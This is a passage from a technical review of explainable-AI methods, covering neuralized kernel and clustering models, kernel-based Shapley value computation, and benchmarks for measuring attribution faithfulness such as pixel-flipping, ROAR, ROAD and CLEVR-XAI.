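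Kauffmann and colleagues tested the method on pairs of images placed side by side. In the training pairs, the left image was always the same digit, such as a zero, and the right one was blank. When they replaced both images with other digits, the method found evidence on both sides. A simpler detector based on a normal distribution gave little weight to the left side, because the distribution allowed for variation there.

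They also adapted pixel-flipping, which removes features in order of their scores and measures how fast the output falls. Greying out a pixel can make an image more unusual, so they instead removed the image's differences from the support vectors, one feature at a time. The output fell faster when features were ranked by the new scores than by sensitivity analysis, the difference from the nearest support vector, or three cruder baselines. However, the new scores are built from the same differences that the test removes, which gives the method an advantage.

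A detector trained on neutral online comments was applied to a sarcastic insult that began with "Fantastic!", and this word got the highest score. The score reflected how rarely the word appears in neutral comments, not its sarcastic use. Common words such as "the" also got scores when they were missing.

### Neuralized clusters

Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, extended neuralization to k-means, which assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest centre. The evidence for one cluster over another is the difference between two squared distances, and the squares of x cancel:

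‖x − u_j‖² − ‖x − u_i‖² = 2(u_i − u_j) · x + ‖u_j‖² − ‖u_i‖²

The right-hand side is a weighted sum with a bias. For example, with a single feature, the squared distance from x = 2 to 6 minus the squared distance from x = 2 to 3 is 16 − 1 = 15, and the weighted sum gives −6 × 2 + 27 = 15.

Kernel k-means allows clusters with irregular shapes by comparing x with the members of each cluster instead of a single centre. Its score for cluster c is the logarithm of the odds that x belongs there, which equals

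β × min over other clusters k { min over j in k { max over i in c { w_ij · x + b_ijk } } }

Here w_ij = 2(u_i − u_j), each b_ijk is a constant, and β sets how sharply the model separates the clusters. The minima and maxima are soft, which makes the formula exact. A point x belongs to cluster c if, for every point j in every other cluster, some point i in c is closer to x than j is.

For example, suppose cluster c contains the points 0 and 3, its only rival contains 6 and 10, and we use ordinary minima and maxima. At x = 2, the closest member of c is 3. Its squared distance to x is 15 less than that of 6 and 63 less than that of 10, so the score for β = 1 is the smaller difference, 15. LRP then propagates the score backward, giving most of it to the nearest rival cluster, then to that cluster's points nearest to x, then to the members of c closest to x, and finally to the features.

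That last step still depends on a reference point. The linear unit in this example is −6x + 27, and the point is at x = 2. With zero as the reference, x gets −12 and the bias gets 27, so the only feature appears to be evidence against the point's own cluster. With the midpoint between 3 and 6 as the reference, x gets −6 × (2 − 4.5) = 15, which is the whole score. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge that zero can be too far from the data and mention rules with closer reference points.

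A more obvious network computes the same function by calculating all the distances first, taking a soft minimum within each cluster and then subtracting. Kauffmann and colleagues prefer the longer version because its first layer is linear, though it needs a unit for every pair of points from different clusters, so two clusters of 1,000 points need a million units. LRP can explain the two networks differently, as it does with the two versions of the shoe-shop network, and neuralization doesn't establish which layers are right.

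Kauffmann and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, with the clusters fixed to match the ten digits. The LRP scores did better in pixel-flipping than sensitivity analysis and gradient times input, but worse than IG and a simple linear approximation. The latter two had an advantage because they measured contributions relative to the same reference image that supplied the replacement pixels. They also required much more computation, since finding this image takes a search for every input.

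A second experiment clustered messages from 20 newsgroups. Only 45% of the messages came from their cluster's main newsgroup, which would normally count as a poor result. But in two messages from different newsgroups, the explanations highlighted "evidence" along with related words such as "court" and "warrant". This suggests that the cluster reflected a legal topic found in more than one newsgroup, though a few selected messages can't show that the clusters are good overall.

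Neuralization can also help explain why an ordinary classifier favors one class over the others. Samek and colleagues rewrite the log-odds of a class as a soft minimum over the differences between its score and the other class scores. In a photograph with a passenger car and a locomotive, both objects raise the raw score for "passenger car", but the locomotive counts against that class in the explanation of the log-odds because it is evidence for a competing class.

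### Shapley values from averaged similarities

Many kernels are products with one factor per feature. The Gaussian kernel is one of them, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. This makes it easier to compute the value function v(S), where S is the set of known features. With k_S for the product of the factors in S and k_rest for the product of the others, the interventional version is

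v(S) = sum over i of α_i × k_S(x, u_i) × [average over m of k_rest(u_m, u_i)]

Apart from b, this is the average output over inputs that combine x with other rows of the data, but computing it doesn't require running the model on each combination. The average similarity in the brackets comes from a kernel mean embedding, which represents a distribution by the average of its kernel functions.

RKHS-SHAP, the method of Chau and colleagues, uses this formula and a similar one for conditional values. The conditional version replaces the plain average with a weighted average that gives more weight to training rows that resemble x on the known features. The weights come from kernel ridge regression. The usual alternative is to estimate a separate conditional distribution for every set of features and sample from it.

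Chau and colleagues tested the method on two features with a banana-shaped relationship, for which they could calculate the correct scores. The interventional scores were exactly as accurate as those of Kernel SHAP, because the two calculations are equivalent, but took much less time to compute. The conditional scores were more accurate than those of a method that assumes normally distributed data. That assumption is false for a banana shape, so the test shows how much a wrong assumption reduces accuracy, but it doesn't compare the method with flexible alternatives.

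RKHS-SHAP directly calculates the value of each feature subset it evaluates, but it still finds the final scores by Kernel SHAP's weighted regression. With many features, those scores are estimates.

Chau and colleagues also used Shapley values during training, to penalize a model for relying on a sensitive feature. In their simulation, that feature had a correlation of 0.9 with another one. When they penalized the sensitive feature's interventional Shapley values, the model could still use the other feature as a substitute, whereas penalizing its conditional Shapley values reduced the influence of both features.

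### Removing a kernel factor

PKeX-Shapley, the method of Mohammadi and colleagues, avoids the sampled regression by replacing a removed feature's factor with 1. Take a single training point with a weight of 1 and factors of 0.5 for x1 and 0.8 for x2. The output is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. It is 0.5 if only x1 is known, 0.8 if only x2 is known, and 1 if neither is. Averaging over both orders gives

x1: ½ (0.5 − 1) + ½ (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.45

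x2: ½ (0.8 − 1) + ½ (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.15

The scores add up to −0.6, which is the output of 0.4 minus the starting value of 1.

The calculation is fast because adding a feature always multiplies a term by that feature's factor. If z_ij is the factor of feature j for training point i, then

φ_j = sum over i of α_i (z_ij − 1) × [weighted sum of products of the other factors]

Because the Shapley weights depend only on a set's size, the bracket requires just the total of all products of each size, which comes from multiplying out a polynomial. For factors of 0.5 and 0.8,

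(1 + 0.5s)(1 + 0.8s) = 1 + 1.3s + 0.4s²

The coefficient 1.3 is the sum of the two factors, and 0.4 is their product. The method reuses partial products to compute the exact scores of all d features in time proportional to d²n.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared the exact scores with regression estimates that used the same value function. With 10 features and 200 sampled sets, the relative errors of all the features added up to about 0.005. With 50 features, the total was more than 9 for 200 sets, an average of 18% per feature, and still more than 1 for 10,000 sets. The exact method took about two seconds per prediction with 50 features, while competing methods needed around 30 seconds with 500 sampled sets.

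The bracket in the formula for φ_j is never negative if the factors are nonnegative, and z_ij − 1 is never positive if the factors are at most 1. If both conditions hold and every weight is positive, no feature can score above zero. This is because a removed feature counts as a perfect match with every training point, which makes the reference value the sum of the weights. Restoring a feature's actual value can never raise the output, and the feature's score measures how much its mismatches reduce the output.

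How well this suits a model depends on the model's weights. In an ordinary SVM with a constant b, training makes the positive and negative weights sum to zero, so the reference output is b. Features can then score above zero, because a mismatch with a negatively weighted point raises the output. In a one-class SVM, the weights are positive and add up to 1, so every score measures how much a feature makes the input less typical.

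For the earlier outlier at (2, 1), PKeX-Shapley gives about (−0.67, −0.32), a ratio of about two to one, whereas the neuralized detector gave (4, 1). Most of the difference comes from the choice of output. Once x1 is known, the typicality g is already close to zero, so x2 can lower it only slightly, but −log g still increases. Applying the same removal rule and Shapley average to −log g also gives (4, 1).

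### Explaining by training points

A kernel machine already divides its output among the training points. The score

R_j = α_j k(x, u_j)

is the exact contribution of training point j, and the scores add up to f(x) − b. They answer a different question from an attribution, namely which past cases the prediction draws on. A doctor may find two similar patients more useful than a list of 50 feature scores.

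Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon recommend this form of explanation for typical inputs. An input that coincides with the only support vector of a one-class SVM is as typical as possible, and moving it in any direction has the same effect, so no feature deserves more credit than another. For a distant outlier they recommend feature scores, because all the support vectors are about equally far away and the useful information is the direction in which the outlier differs.

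Yeh, Kim and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in 2018 with representer points. If training penalizes the squared weights of the last layer and has converged, the output for x is a weighted sum of the similarities between the last layer's input for x and its input for each training point. KernelICL (2026) brings this kind of explanation to pretrained models for tables by making each prediction a weighted average of training labels.

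These scores don't measure how much the prediction would change if a training point were removed. Suppose kernel ridge regression with λ = 0.1 is trained on two identical points, each with a target of 1. Each point gets a weight of 1/2.1, or 0.48, and the prediction at that location is 0.95. Deleting one point and retraining raises the other's weight to 1/1.1, so the prediction becomes 0.91. The deleted point had a score of 0.48, but removing it lowers the prediction by only 0.04.

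### Describing the fitted function

*Interpretable Kernels* (2025) describes the whole fitted function by rewriting a kernel model's predictions as a weighted sum of the original features. If there are more features than training points, the sum can reproduce the predictions for the training points exactly, because a linear formula with that many features can usually match any list of outputs. But it can't follow a curved function everywhere, so its weights may not explain the prediction for a new input.

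ORCA (2026), a method for support vector machines, instead measures how much of the fitted function comes from the effects of single features and how much from interactions between features. An auditor could use this to judge whether the features can be assessed one at a time. A rejected applicant would still need an attribution to find out which features lowered their score.

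## Measuring faithfulness by removing features

A user choosing an attribution method for a deep network wants to know how faithful its scores are, meaning how well they reflect what the network relies on. For ordinary models, researchers usually test this by removing the features with high scores and seeing what happens to the output, because correct scores to compare with exist only for specially built tasks. Samek and colleagues point out that people generally can't supply correct scores, because an expert would first have to understand how the network decides. An expert's view of which features ought to matter may differ from what the network relies on. For example, a faithful explanation of Lipton's pneumonia model would show asthma lowering the risk, which a doctor would reject.

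### Pixel-flipping

The standard version of this test is pixel-flipping:

1. Sort the features by their scores, highest first.
2. Replace the top feature with something uninformative, such as an average colour.
3. Run the model and record its output.
4. Do the same with the next feature, leaving the earlier ones removed, until no features remain.

The recorded outputs form a curve, which researchers usually average over many inputs and compare with the curve for removing features in random order. The faster the attribution's curve falls, the more faithful the attribution. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) summarizes the curve as a single number, the area under it, which should be small.

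Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, define this number as a sum, together with its counterpart for adding features to an empty input:

deletion score = sum over i from 1 to d of f(x with the top i features replaced)

insertion score = sum over i from 1 to d of f(x with all but the top i features replaced)

A good attribution has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. For example, f = 5x1 + x2 outputs 15 at (1, 10), where x1 contributes 5 and x2 contributes 10. If zeros replace the removed features, removing x2 first gives outputs of 5 and then 0, which add up to a deletion score of 5. Removing x1 first gives 10 and then 0, for a score of 10. The insertion scores are 25 with x2 first and 20 with x1 first, so ranking x2 first gives better scores on both measures.

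### Three methods on two image networks

Samek and colleagues used pixel-flipping to compare occlusion, smoothed IG and LRP on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Occlusion covered patches of 32 by 32 pixels, moving 16 pixels at a time. A simple inpainting program filled in the removed pixels to avoid visible artefacts. Removing pixels in the order given by any of the three methods lowered the class score much faster than removing them at random.

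LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. Samek and colleagues attribute this to VGG-16 shrinking the image with standard pooling layers, while ResNet-50 uses convolutions that skip positions. The networks also differ in depth and in their use of skip connections, so this comparison alone can't show that pooling is the reason.

Removing pixels in the order IG ranked them made the score fall by far the fastest at first, but the curve then levelled off. Removing the first 10% of the pixels from one photograph of a greater Swiss mountain dog eliminated most of the score but left the picture looking almost intact. Samek and colleagues conclude that IG had in effect built an adversarial example. With occlusion and LRP, the score fell steadily until no evidence for the class was left.

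This doesn't clearly count against IG. The score did fall, so the network does depend on those pixels, and a faithful account of a network that small changes can fool may have to include the pixels that fool it. But the fall shows only that the network is sensitive to replacing the original pixels with inpainted ones, not that the original pixels contained the evidence for a dog. The levelling-off suggests that much of this evidence was in pixels that IG had ranked low.

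The picture's intact appearance is also weaker evidence than it seems. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, argue that people are poor judges of altered images because their impressions have no connection to the model. In their experiments, one ResNet-50 still recognized objects in images with large areas of uniform colour, while another ResNet-50, trained differently, did not.

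One way to investigate is to train a new network on the altered images. The new network will also do badly if the removed pixels contained the evidence, but it can learn to use what remains if their removal only disrupted the old network's predictions.

### Retraining after removal

Retraining also addresses the main objection to pixel-flipping, which is that removing features creates images unlike any the model saw in training. The model's output may fall because the image is unfamiliar, even if the removed pixels were unimportant. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the fall to both the unfamiliar images and the loss of important pixels.

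Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much a network's accuracy can fall when images look unfamiliar to it. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the altered images, but the original network could not use it.

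Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes an attribution for every training and test image and replaces the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels. For each percentage, it trains five new networks from scratch and averages their accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy means a better attribution. They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. Even the worst possible ranking made accuracy fall quickly without retraining, but with retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

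On three collections of photographs, removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, IG or guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals in the backward pass) lowered the new networks' accuracy no more than random removal did, and usually less. An edge detector that ignored the network did at least as well as these methods. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not beat random removal either. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both beat it easily.

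This fits the adversarial explanation of IG's early lead, since removing the pixels that IG ranks highest can lower a network's score even if they hold little information about the class. However, Samek and colleagues smoothed IG by starting the path from several random points near zero, whereas Hooker and colleagues added noise to the input and used a black reference image. Averaging the results over noisy inputs made IG do worse than it did without smoothing. Hooker and colleagues did not test occlusion or LRP.

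ROAR may also favour attributions that cover whole regions over those that pick out scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that a new network can often make up for scattered missing ones, but it can't recover an object that has been removed completely. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry attributions.

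More seriously, ROAR tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose the model is f = x1 and the feature x2 is a copy of x1. Removing x1 and retraining gives a model that uses x2 and is just as accurate, so ROAR measures no loss, even though the original model used only x1. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the copies of a feature are gone, which is why they test removing several different percentages of the features. ROAR therefore measures which features carry information that the others lack, and these may not be the features a model relies on.

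### Information in the shape of the gap

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another way retraining can mislead. Suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a grey patch on that side. The retrained network can learn the answer from the patch's position. Its accuracy then stays high, so the good attribution scores badly.

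To test how much the patches reveal about an image's class, they trained a network only on black-and-white maps of the removed pixels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy with the maps from one method. A network trained on the full photographs reached 85%.

Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the gaps harder to recognize. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise, so that a network can't detect the exact averages. The table shows how well the rankings of eight methods agreed under different conditions, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation:

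| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | ROAD's fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining hardly changes the ranking of methods with this fill-in, so ROAD skips it. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

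This test was narrow because all eight methods were versions of IG or guided backpropagation. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) covered a wider range, with eight methods, six architectures and four datasets, and found ROAD no more consistent than simple baselines. Consistency also doesn't prove accuracy, since two tests can agree because they share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that ROAD, like ROAR, is biased towards blurry attributions.

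### How the fill-in changes the winner

Blücher and colleagues measured how much the details of pixel-flipping affect its results. They removed whole segments of an image instead of single pixels and combined five ways of filling the gaps, four segment sizes and two networks into 40 versions of the test. These produced 17 different rankings of the same methods when the most relevant segments were removed first, and 23 when the least relevant were. In one comparison of IG, LRP and the plain gradient, with gaps filled from random training images, IG ranked best when the most relevant segments were removed first and worst when the least relevant were. Filling the gaps with a diffusion model reversed both results.

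They trace much of this to how quickly random removal lowers the output. Let b be the average output, a probability between 0 and 1, during random removal. When the most relevant segments are removed first, an attribution can beat random removal by at most b, because the average output can't fall below 0. When the least relevant are removed first, it can beat random removal by at most 1 − b. A destructive fill-in makes b small, so the difference between good and bad attributions can only be small in the first test but can be large in the second.

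Their solution, the symmetric relevance gain, combines the two orders:

SRG = (average output, least relevant first) − (average output, most relevant first)

The maximum value is 1 for any b, and random scores get 0 on average. SRG produced seven different rankings across the 40 versions, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's result fell from 0.011 to 0.0005.

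In the final comparison, on a ResNet-50 with 25 segments per image, Shapley values scored 0.40 to 0.47, depending on the fill-in used to compute them. LRP scored 0.35, removing one segment at a time 0.33, the plain gradient 0.25, IG 0.23 and gradient times input 0.05. The test favors Shapley values because they are computed with the same kind of removal, but they stayed ahead even when their fill-in differed from the test's. IG used its default reference point of zero, and a different one might have raised its score. LRP's lead over IG is not independent evidence for LRP, since two of the three researchers worked at the Technical University of Berlin and Fraunhofer HHI, where LRP's inventors also work.

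Picard and colleagues repeated the SRG test with 12 methods and 10 fill-ins and found it as unstable as the deletion and insertion scores. They suspect that Blücher and colleagues used too few destructive fill-ins, although filling gaps with content from random training images lowers the output quickly.

Even for a linear model, the explanation method that scores best can depend on how removed features are replaced. For f = 5x1 + x2 at (1, 10), replacing features with zero favours removing x2 first. If each removed feature is lowered by 1 instead, removing x1 first gives outputs of 10 and 9, while removing x2 first gives 14 and 9, so removing x1 first lowers the output faster. Replacing with zero favours ranking features by slope times value, as gradient times input does, while lowering by 1 favours ranking by slope alone.

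Picard and colleagues give a similar proof for a fill-in that adds random noise between 0 and 1, but it contains a sign error. The noise raises the feature values on average, so removing the features with the smallest slopes first gives the lowest deletion score, whereas they state that the features with the largest slopes should go first. Their general point that the best ranking depends on the fill-in still holds.

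They also found that, among the fill-ins they tested on image networks, those that removed more information produced stranger images, judged by how far the network's internal response was from its response to the nearest training image. Insertion scores gave steadier rankings than deletion scores, but about 80% of the insertion score came from very strange images. Realistic inpainting can instead fail to remove the evidence. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, inpainting replaces the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues' own fill-in is an image designed to bring the activations just before the network's last layer to zero. It gave a better trade-off between removing information and avoiding strange images, but each network needs its own image.

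### When every ranking gets the same result

With ordinary fill-in values, removing features can't distinguish between attributions for the example network at (3, 2). The output there is 2, and setting either input to zero lowers it to 0. Removing the other input as well changes nothing, so both orders give outputs of 0 and 0 and a deletion score of 0. Adding the inputs back gives 0 and then 2 in either order. SRG is therefore zero for every attribution, as it is for random scores. Replacing removed inputs with 1 instead of 0 also produces a tie, because removing either input then leaves an output of 1.

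Pixel-flipping therefore can't distinguish among (0, 2) from IG, (1, 1) from the Shapley values and (1.8, 0.2) from LRP's gamma rule with γ = 1. More generally, it uses only the order of the scores, so scores of 1.8 and 0.2 give the same result as 1.01 and 0.99, although the two pairs describe very different contributions. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating*, a 2023 paper on evaluating attributions, makes this criticism of removal tests with and without retraining.

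Another measure, infidelity, does use the values. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes it as a test of how well the scores approximate changes in the output. A simple version for the example network removes x1, x2 or both, and predicts the fall in output by adding up the scores of the removed inputs. The actual fall is 2 each time:

| Method | Scores | Predicted falls (x1, x2, both) | Sum of squared errors |
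|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (2, 2) | 2, 2, 4 | 4 |
| Shapley values | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 2 | 2 |
| IG | (0, 2) | 0, 2, 2 | 4 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | (1.8, 0.2) | 1.8, 0.2, 2 | 3.28 |

The Shapley values do best of these four, but scores of (4/3, 4/3) would do better still, with an error of 4/3. A regression like LIME's would give these scores if it were fitted to the same three falls, so this version of the test measures how close an attribution comes to that regression's result. The method that does best also depends on which removals the test includes. Without the joint removal, occlusion would have no error.

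### Comparisons across many methods and metrics

The largest of these comparisons is LATEC, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 methods and 20 metrics on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (objects represented by points in space). Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness. The table gives the ranks of five methods on images for five of these, where 1 is best and 17 is worst:

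| Method | Pixel-flipping | Region perturbation | Insertion | ROAD | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 16 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| IG | 10 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| Expected gradients | 4 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| DeepLIFT with averaged references | 5 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| LRP | 14 | 15 | 14 | 16 | 15 |

Pixel-flipping and region perturbation both remove the most relevant parts of an image first, but occlusion ranks sixteenth under pixel-flipping and third under region perturbation. In LATEC, pixel-flipping blackened 224 individual pixels at a time, while region perturbation replaced square patches with random values. Region perturbation suits occlusion better because occlusion also scores whole patches.

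Klein and colleagues also checked whether different metrics ranked each method more consistently than random ranking would. For occlusion, gradient times input and DeepLIFT, they did so in only about 27% of the cases on images. For Kernel SHAP and expected gradients, which averages IG over many reference points, they did so in a large majority of cases. Kernel SHAP did badly on most of the faithfulness metrics.

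They recommend expected gradients as a first choice, saying it consistently ranks near the top for faithfulness and stability under small changes. The claim about faithfulness is too strong, because expected gradients had an average rank of 8.0 out of 14 on point clouds. LIME ranked better there, at 5.2, even though it was one of the worst methods on images.

LRP ranked eleventh or lower on ten of the eleven faithfulness metrics for images. Klein and colleagues, who did not develop LRP, suggest that it assigns relevance to too few pixels. The low ranking conflicts with the results of Samek and colleagues and of Blücher and colleagues, but the LATEC setup Klein and colleagues used may have put LRP at a disadvantage. They applied the z⁺ rule in every layer of one of their three image networks, a transformer. On convolutional networks, using that rule throughout gives heatmaps that hardly depend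 on the class. They also discarded all negative scores, for every method. The result is a good reason to be cautious about LRP with these settings, but it doesn't show how LRP would do with rules suited to each network.

Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over between datasets and architectures for the same kind of input. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* found that rankings could differ widely between such settings and were stable mainly between checkpoints of the same training run. So a user with a new network can't safely assume that a published ranking applies to it.

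Some of the disagreement arises because the metrics measure different things. Comprehensiveness is the fall in output after removing the top features, and should be large. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those features, and should be small. In the example network, removing either input or keeping only that input reduces the output to 0, so either input alone has the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency. The results are reversed for a function that outputs the larger of its two inputs when the inputs are equal, because either input is enough and neither is necessary. LATEC also includes a metric called sufficiency, but it checks whether inputs with similar heatmaps get the same predicted class. This is the only faithfulness metric on which LRP came first.

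Some newer metrics for language models use the size of each word's score to set how much of that word to remove, so methods with different spreads of scores can remove different amounts of information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, a 2026 paper, argues that this can penalize methods unfairly, and corrects for the expected loss of information.

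Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting several metrics and where they disagree, citing evidence from Tomsett and colleagues that popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly with one another. Recent studies increasingly use several metrics. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) apply ten to five methods on satellite and aerial images, and *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, a 2026 comparison, uses five, two of them for faithfulness. Averaging the results into one ranking can hide differences that matter to a user. Someone looking for the smallest set of words that supports a prediction needs a measure of sufficiency, while someone checking whether a prediction depends on a patient's sex needs to know what happens to the prediction when that feature changes.

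## Testing explanations against known answers, random weights and small changes

Deletion tests evaluate an attribution by altering the input and measuring how the model's output changes, and the result often depends on how the tester alters the input. To avoid this problem, some researchers build tasks in which they know which features matter. Others replace the network's weights with random numbers to see whether the explanation changes, or change the input very slightly to see whether the explanation stays the same.

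### Questions about generated scenes

The arithmetic test for LSTMs worked because the task fixed the right scores. CLEVR-XAI, the artificial-scene test discussed in the dispute over LRP's z⁺ rule, does something similar for images. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, generated 10,000 images of 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions about them, such as what the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Because the scenes are computer-generated, the pixels belonging to that sphere are known, and a good explanation should put most of its score there. The test has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 questions that can involve several objects. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

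Mass accuracy is the share of the total score that lies on the right object. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels the object covers. Suppose the object covers three pixels with scores of 5, 1 and 0, and one background pixel scores 4 while the rest score 0. The object has 6 of the 10 points, so mass accuracy is 0.6. The three highest scores are 5, 4 and 1, and two of them lie on the object, so rank accuracy is 0.67.

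The table gives average results for simple questions that the network answered correctly. Grad-CAM combines the last convolutional layer's outputs, weighted by their average gradients, into a coarse heatmap.

| Method | Mass on the right object | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| IG | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
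| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

IG and LRP both assign almost no score to the background, but IG assigns 26% of its score to the wrong objects, compared with 11% for LRP. The methods ranked in much the same order on complex questions.

Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by their results on the benchmark itself, so these figures show what the methods can do with good settings. IG scored 0.71 with the average colour as its reference but only 0.27 with a black image. LRP did best with the z⁺ rule in every hidden layer and the pixel rule in the first, and very poorly with the epsilon rule in every layer. A user with an ordinary photograph has no known answers to tune the settings against. Samek is also one of LRP's inventors, so these results are not independent support for LRP.

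A high score shows that the heatmap highlights the object the question is about, but not why the network gave its answer. The network has to use the sphere's pixels to decide whether the sphere is metal or rubber, so a heatmap could score a perfect 1 and look identical for both answers. This is close to what Sixt and Landgraf found for the z⁺ rule. A low score is ambiguous too, since the network might recognize a shape by its shadow, which lies outside the object. Shadows probably don't explain the ranking, though, because LRP still scored 0.87 and IG 0.70 on questions about colour, where shadows don't help.

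### Signals planted in time series

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, instead use artificial time series in which they know which numbers carry the signal. Most of the series consist of 2,500 numbers of random noise, one for each of 50 features at 50 time steps. In a typical dataset, they add 1 to a block of these numbers for one class and subtract 1 for the other, and a network has to tell the classes apart. Ten layouts and seven kinds of noise give 70 datasets. When they remove numbers, they replace them with new draws from the same noise to avoid giving the network unfamiliar inputs. They also measure precision, the share of the highlighted numbers that carry a signal, and recall, the share of the signal that the method highlights.

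The methods usually found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every feature at those steps. On LSTMs, removing the values a method ranked highest lowered accuracy about as much as removing values at random. The methods whose top-ranked values lowered accuracy fastest when removed mostly had the worst precision and recall, so doing well on a deletion test may not mean that a method found the right features.

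Ismail and colleagues suspected that the methods confuse importance over time with importance across features, so they scored the two separately. Their method hides one time step at a time and measures how much all the importance scores change. It then does the same for features at the important steps and multiplies the two results. On a temporal convolutional network, which slides filters along the time axis, this raised a combined measure of the gradient's precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 for a fixed block and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving one. The gain is modest, and the method takes much more computation.

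Low recall doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because a network need not use every number that carries a signal. In the larger layouts, over 875 of the 2,500 numbers carry one. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average of four of them has the right sign 97.7% of the time. A network that used only those four would be accurate, and a faithful explanation of it would have almost no recall. Ismail and colleagues found that the network's architecture affected precision and recall more than the choice of method did. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) later improved some networks' scores on the same benchmark by changing their training, which also suggests that part of the problem lay in the networks.

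Low precision is harder to justify, but it can be justified on some of the datasets. In one kind of noise, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a new disturbance. A network can then remove most of the noise from the first value inside the block by subtracting 0.9 times the value just before it. The benchmark counts highlighting that earlier value as a mistake because it carries no signal, even though it is useful to the network.

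### A feature that only cancels noise

Such a feature is a suppressor. It is not associated with the target, but it helps the model remove noise from a feature that is. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Blood pressure may be related to a disease that has nothing to do with age, but normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading.

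In a simple version by Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, the model has to recover a signal s despite an independent disturbance d:

x1 = s + d

x2 = d

f = x1 − x2 = s

If s is 1 and d is 3, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. Occlusion, Shapley values, IG and LRP-0, which agree on linear models when the reference point is zero, all give the scores (4, −3). The score of x2 is three times the size of the output, although x2 alone is useless for predicting s.

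Haufe and colleagues say that a method has the statistical association property if it gives non-zero scores only to features associated with the target. Gradients, IG, LRP, LIME and Shapley values all lack this property. Pixel-flipping doesn't reveal this, because removing x2 ruins the prediction, so a large score for x2 looks faithful. Wilming et al. (2022) tested common methods on artificial data in *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables* and found that most could not tell suppressors from important features.

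One can reply that the scores describe the model correctly, because the formula contains x2 and an error in x2 changes the output. If a hospital's software recorded every patient's age as zero, the predictions would be wrong, and an explanation that gave age no score would not show why. On this view, −3 correctly describes the formula and is wrong only if someone reads it as describing the disease.

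*True to the Model or True to the Data?* had already separated these two uses. For loan applicants who wanted a different decision, interventional Shapley values were more useful for changing the model's output. In a study of biological data, conditional values identified more of the true features when the model used only a few of them. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) likewise recommends conditional values for exploring relationships in the data. This advice could serve as a reply to Haufe and colleagues, though neither paper was written as one.

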